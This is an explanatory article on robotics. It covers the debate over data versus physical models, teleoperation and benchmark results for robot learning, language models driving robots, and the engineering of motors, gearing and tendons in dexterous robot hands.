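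The web contains hardly any record of robot actions, so the company collects its own data. It trains on many tasks and several kinds of robot in the hope that each new task will need little extra data. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg gives the example of a coffee-making robot that pressed the grounds so hard it almost lifted itself off the table. After people had corrected it in 30 to 50 attempts, it pressed much more gently. The model had already trained on millions of attempts at various tasks, and Springenberg was surprised that so few corrections made a difference.

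He also says that learning to press coffee more gently didn't make the robot any better at folding boxes. The company can repeat the method for each new fault, but improvements on one task don't yet carry over much to others. Hausman sees more carryover from the broad initial training, after which new tasks are easier to add and the robot can do some of them without specific training. Levine describes a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the extra one back into the bin, which nobody at the company had expected.

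Adding more data has limits here too. On three tasks, including box-folding, the company found that performance stopped improving when it collected more data in the same way. It made further progress by letting the robot learn from its own attempts and from people's corrections. This suggests that the data gap isn't only a matter of quantity, since the next thousand hours may help much less than the first. In Automated's May podcast *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine emphasizes finding the right real-world data and learning from it efficiently.

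Physical Intelligence and Goldberg both expect working robots to become the main source of data, and Hausman thinks the data from them will eventually exceed everything on the internet. They disagree about how to get there. Hausman warns that robotics start-ups tend to choose one application, cut corners to make it work and end up as, for example, warehouse picking companies, a description that fits Ambi fairly closely. He also rejects Goldberg's mixture of learning and engineering. "I don't think there's the best of both worlds," he says, because in his experience building known physics into a model limits what else it can learn.

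Patel raised a problem for both plans. Huge numbers of people already used language models in 2025, yet this hadn't produced any obvious cycle in which the models learned every job from experience. Levine replied that developers study how people use the models and improve them accordingly, and that robots might learn from experience more easily, because a badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can try again. That seems right for T-shirts, but it's less clear for mistakes that are harder to notice, such as tightening a screw slightly too much.

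### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated the closing debate at ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for data. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for models, meaning explicit descriptions of how the world works, such as the laws of physics. Science Robotics published a version of the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), without Kaelbling as a co-author.

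*Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) explains that the speakers in the debate had to defend an assigned side in three minutes and then move gradually towards their own opinions. All six turned out to hold views somewhere between the two sides.

Tedrake had the best evidence that data matters. His team taught a two-armed robot with simple grippers to core and slice apples, which differ in size and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Rus argued that physics gives clean models only in controlled settings, and that nobody can derive laundry-folding from first principles. Her group puts sensors on volunteers to record their movements and fingertip pressure as they cook. Garg argued that robotics had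 split into communities with incompatible methods, and that data was giving them a common foundation for the first time in years. He thought researchers would have to do a lot of experimental work before they could go back to theory.

On the other side, Billard said that a dataset's value lies in the new information it adds, so scaling up for its own sake is wasteful. This fits what Physical Intelligence found when its performance stopped improving, and it is a good objection to measuring data in years. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of data and prior knowledge, so the question is how much of each to use. She warned that a system without models may work until it suddenly fails. Park also worried about rare failures, since a robot that handles more than 99% of cases can still do terrible harm in the rest. He mocked the tedium and expense of having people collect all the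 data.

During the discussion, an audience question about synthetic data made it clear that a simulator is itself a model, so anyone who trains on simulated data is using both data and models. When the subject turned to safety, Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a robot using only explicit models and no learning shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor, and he jokingly suggested that the data side try the same thing the following year.

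Tedrake concluded that robots will probably need both, that it's unsettled which should lead, and that solving robotics "may take decades". Paxton, who used to favour planning and separate modules, concluded that data will solve robotics "eventually". He doesn't think human demonstrations will be enough, and expects robots to collect more of the data themselves.

### What they sell and what they expect

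Most of these people have money or careers invested in the approach they recommend, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Goldberg's remedy is also the business plan of Ambi, where he is chief scientist, and he says openly that a backlash against overhyped humanoids would hurt the company. Physical Intelligence develops models meant to work on any robot, which would be worth less if customers mainly needed better hands. Trade in the data itself is also growing. In May 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners and sell the recordings to robotics companies.

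In an August 2025 interview with UC Berkeley News, the roboticist Ken Goldberg said that humanoid surgeons and household butlers wouldn't arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years". He does expect robots within the next decade that can pick things up off the floor and put them away, but he thinks it will be a long time before a robot can tie a bow tie.

The next month Levine gave 2030 as his median estimate for a robot that can run a household on its own, and hoped that robots would be doing some useful job for real customers within one or two years. Hausman says the company had expected its first commercial use to take about five years and reached it in 2025. That was an early success for the general approach, but folding chocolate boxes requires far less of a robot than keeping house. Goldberg will have been wrong if a robot can run an ordinary home unaided before the end of August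 2035. Levine's forecast is harder to refute, because a median of 2030 allows an even chance that it will take longer.

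## What today's robots can do when a person or a better model drives them

Anyone with a robot can already test Hausman's argument by letting a person drive it. If the person can complete a task, the robot mainly lacks the policy to do it autonomously.

Robots controlled by people have done some fiddly jobs. In *DexPilot* (Handa, Van Wyk and colleagues, 2019), operators moved their bare hands in front of cameras to make a robot hand and arm with 23 motorized joints take money out of a wallet. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI (2026) concludes that their hardware was good enough for a bartender but their software wasn't. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot hand controlled live by a person in sensor gloves won events that included connecting cables and opening bottles, according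 to the glove maker's post *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*.

Testing a robot by having a person drive it can make the hardware look worse than it is. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches. They watch the contact through a camera, often with the robot's fingers in the way, and the robot responds with a delay. Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges, worked in 2008 on a robot with a 22-DoF hand on one arm and a big two-fingered gripper on the other. He recalls in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that the hand was so hard to control that he did most tasks with the gripper, so the results would have made the gripper look like the better hand.

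But the test can also make the hardware look better than it is. Completing a task slowly doesn't show that a robot is fast or durable, and teleoperation videos tend to show tasks that somebody expected to work.

### One hand, three ways of driving it

A user study of a new way to drive a robot shows how much the controls matter. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, compared three interfaces with ten people who had never used any of them. The robot arm was the same throughout, as was the hand, the MIDAS hand with 283 touch points. With DexDirect, the operator holds a handle on the robot's wrist and drags the arm around while its motors cancel its weight. A webcam watches the operator's other hand, and the robot's fingers copy it. The second interface, TeleDex, moves the arm by tracking a phone the operator carries. The third, AnyTeleop, uses only cameras. The finger control was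 the same in all three.

Each person had a minute to practise a task, then two minutes to complete it as many times as possible, or three minutes for pulling a block from a Jenga tower. The average success rates were:

| Task | DexDirect | TeleDex | AnyTeleop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a Jenga block | 94% | 69% | 44% |
| Unplug a USB connector | 95% | 81% | 39% |
| Turn a rotating tray, then move a cube | 96% | 85% | 50% |
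| Erase a word from a whiteboard | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| Type "bot" on a keyboard | 71% | 32% | 0% |

DexDirect users were also faster, taking about 10 seconds for a successful Jenga pull, compared with 50 seconds for TeleDex users. In 110 minutes of working time per interface, the group had 481 successes with DexDirect (more than four a minute), 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop (about one every four minutes).

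The videos suggest that people using AnyTeleop failed to wipe the whiteboard because they couldn't judge how far the hand was from the board, so they pressed too lightly or unsteadily. If the group had tried only AnyTeleop, it could easily have concluded that the robot itself couldn't do the task. At the keyboard, the robot responded so late that a quick tap became a long press, and the same letter appeared several times.

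None of the three interfaces gave operators any feeling in their fingertips. DexDirect's handle passes on some of the force when the robot touches something, which may explain part of its advantage, but the study didn't separate that effect from the shorter delay or the more natural movement. The team also compared its own invention with a version of AnyTeleop's arm control that it had rebuilt itself, so other laboratories may not find a gap of the same size.

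DexDirect is also a better test of the hand than of the arm. The person's muscles push the eraser along the board, so success doesn't show that the arm's motors could control that pressure. Kim and colleagues later trained a policy that had to move the arm itself. After 200 demonstrations, it put a cube on a box in 18 of 20 attempts, but that task is much easier than wiping a board or typing.

### The Robot Olympics

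Holson's challenges came closer to a direct contest between the camps, because he picked tasks that he thought a simple gripper with cameras couldn't do. Robots trained on demonstrations were already folding towels well, so he looked for tasks that needed more force, touch or precision. He published 15 of them in September 2025, after filming himself doing each one.

He reasoned that a robot needs one strong finger that moves separately from the others to spray window cleaner. To spread peanut butter, it has to pick up a knife and then shift its grip until it can push hard. If a key is dropped into its palm, the robot has to turn it the right way round without putting it down. People open a dog-waste bag by sliding their fingertips against each other. Some of the jobs would also get the robot wet, which most robots don't tolerate.

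The robot had to work on its own, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. By early 2026 the results stood as follows, with PI standing for Physical Intelligence:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: PI |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
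| Tools | Clean a window: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange: PI, but with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: PI | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

Physical Intelligence published all its entries in December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge. Scientific American credits the company with 11 tasks, but Understanding AI credits it with 10 because the robot used a tool on the orange, which the rules didn't allow. The task of turning a key was also easier than the one Holson had in mind, because the robot picked the key up from a table and could use both grippers to turn it. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson's follow-up post of January 2026, lists the one-handed version as still open.

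The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Physical Intelligence also reports average "task progress" of 72%, which gives partial credit for unfinished attempts. If both averages cover the same attempts, the failed ones got about 40% of the way on average, since (72 − 52) ÷ 48 ≈ 0.42. The comparison model without earlier robot training averaged only 9% progress. Both models presumably controlled the same grippers, so the difference came from training.

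People had already done the tasks by operating the robot before the policy learned them. For the sock, the company used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. The gripper could therefore turn a sock inside out, and the policy failed at least partly because it didn't reproduce what the operators had done. The company didn't say how often the operators failed too. Nearly all the tasks took the robot four to ten times as long as a person, so the entries are weak evidence that the hardware could work at human speed.

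Holson's first reaction, printed in the newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, was that he had been wrong to think the tasks needed force feedback, many-fingered hands or a robot built to get wet. Physical Intelligence had done them with "pure vision and pincer grippers". He later visited the company and learned that its robots had no force sensing, he told Scientific American. He had expected at least the key and peanut butter tasks to need it.

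Holson's explanation is that a wrist camera can capture some of the effects of force, such as the rubber on the fingers bending and the knife squashing the bread. With enough examples, a model can learn how much squashing is right. A robot without force sensors may also get some information about force from its joints, since a blocked arm stops short of its target by a distance that grows with the force. Friction in the gears makes this information unreliable for light touches, and it isn't clear from Holson's remarks whether Physical Intelligence's policy used it. These results can't show how much touch sensors would have helped, because that requires testing the same robot with and without them.

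Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still worries about reliability, since the same policy might fail with a different sock on a different table. He estimates that each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data.

### The same robot with a better model

A better model can stand in for the human driver. If the success rate jumps when a new model runs on the same robot, the old model was limiting the robot's performance on those tasks.

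In autumn 2026 people began running this experiment with general language models, which most roboticists had thought useful mainly for planning. The model takes in camera images and outputs where the gripper should go, and ordinary software computes the joint angles. An OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) calls the results after five rounds "astonishingly good". The arm cost about $150, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026). The same article describes tests in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20.

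The best evidence comes from the robotics company XDOF, which tests models on real two-armed robots. Its benchmark has 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The new model was the first to tie a knot in a rope on this benchmark. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. This November result suggests that the grippers did not cause those failures.

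Robot hands can't have improved much in two months. The same jump also appears across other tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and finds no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then sharp improvement over the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots. Most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved, though, and the robots are still slow.

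How a model is connected to a robot also affects how well it performs, as it did for the people in the DexDirect study. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. A low score may therefore be due to the connection, even when the model and the robot's body are both good enough.

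The most ambitious of these tests, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had language models control a whole simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

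GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks, which included pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf. The models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 combined attempts at loading a dishwasher. No attempt at the laundry task ended with any items in the washing machine.

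A simulated success is weaker evidence than a real one. Simulated motors and fingers don't overheat or break unless someone programs them to. Simulated friction and contact are only approximate, which matters little for walking across a room but a lot for handling a wet plate. The time a model takes to think may also be easier to hide in simulation, whereas a real plate keeps sliding while the model decides what to do. *Robot-Use Agents* identifies the long delay between a language model's commands as one of the main limits on this kind of control.

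The failures with dishes and laundry are also hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis doesn't report results for a person driving the same virtual robot. The robot's three-fingered hands may be poorly suited to holding plates, or the models may control the hands badly. In the HandsOn benchmark, human operators had completed the tool-use and precise-fitting tasks that the policies nearly always failed, which suggests that the policies caused those failures, at least within the simulation.

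Sometimes a hint is enough to show that a robot's hands can do a task its model failed at. In another simulated test, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

### Which tasks point to the body

On this evidence, the policy was the main obstacle for socks, keys, knots and T-shirts, as long as the robot is allowed to work slowly. A person or a newer model has done all of these tasks with simple grippers. The cause is less certain for the puzzle piece. Astra's 2 successes show that the arm can do it, but a looser or less precise arm is harder to control, so the arm and the model may both have contributed to the 18 failures.

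The dress shirt task is the clearest example of hardware being the limit. Physical Intelligence's gripper doesn't fit inside the sleeve, so no operator or model could have used it to do the task as Holson set it. The company planned to fix this in its next version of the hardware. The same gripper couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In April 2026 the Chinese company RobotEra announced that its robot had done so, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). RobotEra used its own model and its own robot, so the speed could have come from either, but a different hand evidently made the task possible.

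A robot's hardware can also limit how long it works, even with a skilled driver. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system called TWIST, in which a humanoid copies its operator's whole-body movements. It worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when the robot crouched, and a robot that ran too long would shut down and collapse. A better policy might strain the motors less.

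Holson's second set of challenges, from January 2026, puts more weight on strength and speed. A robot has to hammer in a nail, stretch a fitted sheet over a mattress and catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away. In September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. A robot may take ten times as long as Holson, which gives it 46 minutes for the duvet cover. The extra time doesn't help with the egg, which arrives from three feet away in less than half a second even at a gentle 2 metres per second. A missed catch under teleoperation would also be weak evidence that the hand is at fault, because an operator working through a camera and a delay might miss the egg even with a good hand.

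## Fitting enough strength and speed into a hand

People use the same muscles to catch an egg, which takes speed, and to hammer in a nail, which takes strength. But gearing a motorized finger for strength makes it slower and harder to move by pushing on it. Instrumental, which sells software to manufacturers, reports in *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that most companies choose only simple factory tasks for robot hands, because actuators are the limiting factor in complex ones.

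### Muscle and motor

A muscle pulls on a bone through a tendon. An electric motor sends current through copper wire in a magnetic field. This produces a sideways force on the surface of the rotor, the part that spins. The force is weak for the area it acts on, but a small rotor can turn thousands of times a minute. The figures below are rounded textbook values, and individual muscles and motors vary a lot.

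| | Skeletal muscle | Small electric motor |
|---|---|---|
| Force per square centimetre (of muscle cross-section or rotor surface) | 10 N sustained, up to 35 N briefly | about 1 N sustained, a few newtons briefly |
| Power per kilogram | about 50 W sustained, 200–300 W briefly | 100–300 W sustained, several times more briefly |
| Share of energy that becomes movement | 20–25% | 50–85%, before losses in the gears |
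| Main way of losing heat | blood flow | conduction through the casing |

Motors are already more powerful and efficient than muscle. But power is force times speed, and motors get most of their power from speed, while a hand mostly needs force.

Holding an object still is hard on both muscles and motors because nothing moves, so all the energy they use turns into heat. A person can sustain half of their maximum grip for about a minute, but only about a tenth of it for a long time.

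### Why small motors are weak

Suppose an engineer shrinks every dimension of a motor by the same factor and keeps the same materials and magnetic field. The motor's torque, or turning force, is the push per unit of rotor surface area, times that area, times the rotor's radius. Area scales with the square of the motor's size, L, and radius scales with L. If the push per unit area stayed the same, torque would therefore scale with L³, as mass does.

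It doesn't, because a smaller motor has a thinner layer of copper and so carries less current around the rotor. At the same current density (current per unit of copper cross-section), the push also shrinks in proportion to L, and

torque ∝ current density × L⁴.

A small motor cools better, which partly makes up for this. The heat it produces grows with current density² × L³, and the heat it can shed at a given temperature grows with its surface area, L². The highest current density it can sustain is therefore proportional to 1/√L, so sustained torque grows with L³·⁵ and torque per kilogram with √L.

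By this estimate, a motor half the size weighs an eighth as much and sustains about an eleventh of the torque, so its torque per kilogram is roughly 30% lower. Producing the same torque as the original would generate 32 times as much heat, because heat at a fixed torque is proportional to 1/L⁵. Real small motors perform even worse, since the air gap and wire insulation can't shrink in proportion.

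Muscle avoids this problem because its force grows with its cross-section, L², and its leverage with L, so torque per kilogram stays the same at any size. Pei reports that a hand with many joints typically contains 16–20 motors, each only 6–8 millimetres across.

### What the gears cost

Gears turn a motor's spare speed into force. Without friction, a gear ratio of N multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N.

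The ratio has a much larger effect on inertia, which is resistance to a change in speed. If the joint turns at a speed ω, the rotor turns at Nω. A rotor with inertia J then has a kinetic energy of

½ J (Nω)² = ½ (N²J) ω².

Anyone pushing on the finger therefore feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by N². Increasing the gear ratio tenfold gives the finger ten times the force but makes the rotor's inertia, as felt at the finger, a hundred times larger.

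A hypothetical but realistic motor is 13 millimetres across, sustains 5 millinewton-metres of torque (0.005 N·m) and spins at up to 12,000 turns a minute. Its rotor has an inertia of 5 × 10⁻⁸ kg·m². The motor bends a straight finger, 10 centimetres long and 40 grams in mass, at the knuckle.

| | Ratio 20:1 | Ratio 200:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained torque at the knuckle | 0.1 N·m | 1 N·m |
| Sustained force at the fingertip | 1 N | 10 N |
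| Top speed of the joint | 3,600° per second | 360° per second |
| Rotor inertia felt at the joint | 0.00002 kg·m² | 0.002 kg·m² |
| Mass felt at the fingertip, including the finger | 15 g | 213 g |
| Force needed to push the fingertip back | 0.04 N | 0.4 N |
| Peak force on hitting something at 0.5 m/s | 4 N | 16 N |

The force needed to push the fingertip back is based on an assumed motor drag of 0.2 millinewton-metres, which the gears multiply by N. Friction in the gears would add to this force, usually more at the higher ratio. The peak collision force is speed × √(stiffness × mass), with the same fingertip stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre as in the mug example.

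That mug needed 4 newtons from each finger when dry and 10 when wet. The 20:1 finger can't hold it in either case, and the 200:1 finger can just hold it wet. But the 200:1 finger is too slow to tap like a person's. Tapping six times a second, with the finger swinging through about 30 degrees each time, requires a peak speed of about 565° per second. The 200:1 finger also doesn't respond to any touch lighter than 0.4 newtons, and it hits things about four times as hard. When it stops against a table, the rotor is still spinning, and the rotor's momentum passes through the gear teeth and can break them.

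A smaller motor makes these problems worse. By the scaling above, an 8-millimetre version would sustain only about 0.9 millinewton-metres and would need a ratio of about 1,100:1 to press with 10 newtons. Its rotor would feel like 530 grams at the fingertip, compared with 200 grams for the larger motor.

Springs between the motor and the finger can make a hand faster and tougher. The Awiwi hand, from the German aerospace centre DLR, had elastic tendons that stored energy and released it quickly. Pei reports finger speeds of about 3,500° per second, more than five times what its motors could reach alone, and the hand survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer. But springs also reduce precision, because the finger moves when something pushes on it.

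### The heat of a long grip

Higher gearing does help with holding on. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is

heat = current² × resistance.

Suppose the 13-millimetre motor gives off 1.5 watts of heat at its sustained torque, which is enough to hold 10 newtons with a 200:1 gear ratio. At 20:1, the same grip would need ten times the current and produce a hundred times the heat, or 150 watts, which would quickly burn out such a small motor.

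Even 1.5 watts per motor is a problem when one hand has twenty motors. If all of them worked at their limit, they would give off 30 watts of heat, about as much as a small soldering iron. A surface the size of a hand loses roughly 0.4 watts to still air for each degree it is warmer than the air, so the hand would end up about 75 °C hotter than the room. Few grips load every motor fully, and some heat escapes through the wrist, but the hand can't get rid of much more. Copper's resistance also rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a hot motor needs more power for the same grip.

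A cool motor can briefly produce well over its sustained torque. Doubling the torque quadruples the heat, which may be safe during a two-second squeeze but ruin the motor if the squeeze lasts two minutes. A vendor's peak force is therefore a poor guide to how long a hand can carry a bucket. Some screw drives lock under load and hold an object without current, but the friction that locks them also prevents anyone from pushing the finger back.

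### Where to put the motors

The most direct arrangement puts a small motor and gearbox at each joint, inside the finger or palm. Vendors call this direct drive, or quasi-direct drive, even when there are gears. Force reaches the fingertip through the finger's rigid segments, every joint can move separately, and each motor angle always corresponds to the same joint angle, which makes the hand easier to simulate and control. The drawbacks are heat, modest force and added weight, since the motors nearer the knuckle have to carry the ones further out. Sharpa says its W02 has 21 DoF, weighs less than 750 grams and presses with 20 newtons at a fingertip. Unitree lists its Dex5-S at 22 DoF and 620 grams.

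Linkerbot's O30, another hand of this type, weighs 740 grams and has a rated load of 30 kilograms, according to company figures in Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026). If four fingers shared that load equally, each would carry about 74 newtons, far more than the fingertip forces other makers report for similar hands. So the rating probably describes a load hanging close to the palm, as when a person carries a suitcase.

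In a linkage hand, a motor usually turns a screw, which pushes a rod, and a set of hinged bars carries the push along the finger. The screw acts like a gear with a very high ratio. The fingers of a simple linkage hand can close firmly around a box, and Linkerbot says that each finger of its six-motor O6 can take more than 3 kilograms. But the joints share motors, so the fingers can't do much with a pen. Linkage hands don't have to share motors this much. Pei describes a university hand, DexLink, that has 16 motors for 20 joints and weighs only 320 grams.

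Moving the motors to the forearm makes room for bigger ones, with tendons carrying their force through the wrist to the fingers. Under the scaling above, a motor twice the size sustains eleven times the torque, so it needs less gearing. For the same fingertip force, its rotor adds only a quarter as much inertia at the fingertip. Tesla's Optimus V3 has 25 actuators in each forearm for 22 degrees of freedom in the hand, according to patent analyses that Pei cites.

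Tendons rub against their guides wherever they bend. If a tendon's bends add up to half a turn and the friction coefficient is 0.1, only about 73% of the motor's pull reaches the finger (e⁻⁰·¹π ≈ 0.73). When an outside force pushes the finger open, friction acts the other way and the finger resists with about 137% of the motor's pull. The same motor current can therefore correspond to quite different forces at the fingertip.

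Another difficulty is that bending the wrist can also bend the fingers. If a tendon passes 1 centimetre from the wrist's axis, bending the wrist by 60 degrees changes the length of the tendon's path by about 1 centimetre. That is enough to bend a finger joint by 60 degrees if the tendon has the same leverage there. Tesla's design routes the tendons to limit this change.

Hybrid hands use tendons to close the fingers, and small motors or linkages in the palm to spread them and move the thumb. This uses the big motors where strength matters most, but the maker has to build and maintain two kinds of drive in one hand. Xiaomi's hybrid hand has 26 motors for 21 DoF. The extra motors may be needed because a tendon can only pull, so moving a joint forcefully in both directions takes a second tendon. One research hand has five motors in the forearm for gripping and ten in the palm for fine movements,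 and weighs 1.4 kilograms in total.

Hydraulic hands push fluid through tiny valves into cylinders that move the joints. Force is pressure times area, so at 100 bar, a moderate pressure for hydraulics, a piston only 5 millimetres across pushes with almost 200 newtons. No small motor can push nearly that hard without gears. But the robot has to carry a pump, and the valves are complex and can leak. Sanctuary AI has shown its hydraulic hand, which has 21 degrees of freedom, turning a cube using only its fingertips. DexCo, a soft hydraulic hand from a university laboratory, presses with 34.4 newtons at a fingertip and returns to the same position to within 0.03 millimetres.

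Artificial muscles are still mostly a research subject. Some are liquid-filled pouches that shorten when a high voltage squeezes them. In one musculoskeletal hand, these pouches sit in the forearm and pull on tendons. The hand gives way naturally on contact and can detect a grasp from changes in its electric current. Other artificial muscles are shape-memory wires, which shorten when heated. They pull very hard for their thickness, but they waste most of the energy they use and have to cool before they can relax. The CYJ Hand-0, which has 21 DoF, uses these wires only to open its fingers, and motors close them.

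### The Atlas hand

In October 2026, Boston Dynamics showed a redesigned hand for its Atlas humanoid, with the motors in the joints. The earlier three-fingered hand had seven degrees of freedom, and its swivelling thumb let it do much of what a five-fingered robot hand can do, according to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*. The new four-fingered hand has 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each of the other fingers.

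To decide how many fingers Atlas needed, the company had employees tape their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and note what they could no longer do. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that the team concluded a fifth finger wasn't worth three more actuators. The test was sensible and easy to run, but it was weak, because a taped little finger still adds strength to the grip, and a day at an engineering company may not include much of the work that Atlas will do in a factory.

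All 13 actuators are identical and replaceable, and no cables run across the joints, where bending tends to wear them out. Using a single design gives the company only one part to build, test and keep in stock, but it makes some actuators stronger than necessary. To press with 10 newtons, a knuckle 10 centimetres from the fingertip needs 1 N·m of torque, while a joint 2.5 centimetres from it needs only 0.25 N·m. An actuator strong enough for the knuckle is therefore four times as strong as the last joint needs, and that joint is where extra weight and width are most awkward. The hand is slightly larger than an average person's, and its fingers spread much wider than human fingers can.

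The engineers also slightly reduced the grip force to make the hand easier to control, because earlier versions had been stronger than necessary, according to Губайловский. This could be a good trade, because lowering the gear ratio by 20% would reduce the force by 20% but cut the rotor inertia felt at the joint by 36% (0.8² = 0.64). The joints are backdrivable, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a robotics newsletter. Boston Dynamics still lists a load of more than 45 kilograms for the new hand.

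Atlas can now turn an object within one hand, regrip it when it starts to slip, and hold a drill, grinder, nail gun or welding torch while pulling the trigger. A simple gripper can hold a drill, but it has no spare finger for the trigger. Boston Dynamics designed the hand so that a simulator could reproduce it accurately, and has begun transferring skills learned in simulation to the real hand.

The design suits a factory, but other companies have reached different conclusions for the home. Figure, whose Figure 03 humanoid has five-fingered hands, thinks household work needs more than three fingers, according to Popular Science. Nobody has yet compared the two designs on the same household tasks.

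### How many joints are enough?

People don't agree on how many DoF a human hand has. Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield told Fast Company Middle East that it has about 27. People usually reach 27 by counting four for each finger, five for the thumb and six for the position and orientation of the wrist. Without the wrist, the total is 21, about as many as the leading robot hands have.

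Some companies now go far beyond that. Gasgoo reports 38 DoF for one Chinese hand and 47 for another. The second hand's maker says 42 of the 47 are independent, but the hand has 21 actuators, which can't move 42 joints independently unless each contains more than one motor. Buyers should ask what the company is counting.

The most detailed evidence on how many degrees of freedom (DoF) a hand needs comes from Xiaomi, which studied 1,827 standard factory procedures. Pei reports that the average success rate in stable grasping was 15–38% higher for hands with 17–21 DoF than for hands with 6–15. Beyond 23, extra joints added less and less. Xiaomi also looked for joints that usually move together and could therefore share a motor. For example, the last joint of a finger bends about a third as far as the one before it. Xiaomi suggests sharing a motor when the correlation between two joints is above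 0.8. At 0.8, a fixed linear rule would leave 36% of the variation in the second joint's movement unexplained (1 − 0.8²), which might matter for threading a needle but would hardly matter for lifting a crate.

Xiaomi makes a 21-DoF hand, so it has an interest in this result. Hands with more joints may also have better motors or sensors. The study measured whether a grasp was stable, which is only the first part of using a tool. The diminishing returns are more believable than the exact range, because a company that wanted to sell ever more joints would have had little reason to report them.

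A review of 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025 found that in-hand manipulation, meaning moving an object within one hand, didn't benefit from a human-like design, but that more complex mechanisms were associated with a wider range of tasks. So extra joints may help even if they aren't where a person's are, as with Atlas's widely spreading fingers. The causation could also run the other way, because a laboratory that wants to study many tasks is likely to build or buy a complex hand.

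Designers who copy human bones and muscles object that anatomy can help them find out which structures matter for control. There is some support for this from parts of the hand that robot makers used to neglect, such as the palm. One research hand was clearly better at learning to turn a cube with a jointed palm than with a fixed one. A human-like hand may also make it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people, whether or not the hand itself is better at the task.

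One degree of freedom is enough for many jobs, as Physical Intelligence's grippers have shown. But some tasks need several fingers. Chris Paxton's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* gives the example of turning an object around within the hand.

### How close robot hands are to human ones

If their makers' figures are right, robot hands now roughly match human hands in number of joints, and the best also match them in grip strength, but robot hands are weaker at the fingertips. The human values here are again rounded.

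| | People | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| DoF, without the wrist | about 21 | 20–22 in leading hands |
| Strongest grip with the whole hand | about 300 N for women, 500 N for men | 70 N (BrainCo's Revo 3) to 500 N (Pantheon Hand 20) |
| Force at one fingertip | 50–80 N when pinching against the thumb | about 15 N (Wuji Hand) to 20 N (Sharpa W02) |
| Weight | 400–500 g, without the forearm muscles | 600–750 g for hands with the motors inside |

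The Pantheon hand weighs 290 grams, less than a human hand, but its drive is separate, so that figure presumably leaves out the motors. Muscles in the forearm also help move the human hand, so a fair comparison would weigh everything from the elbow down.

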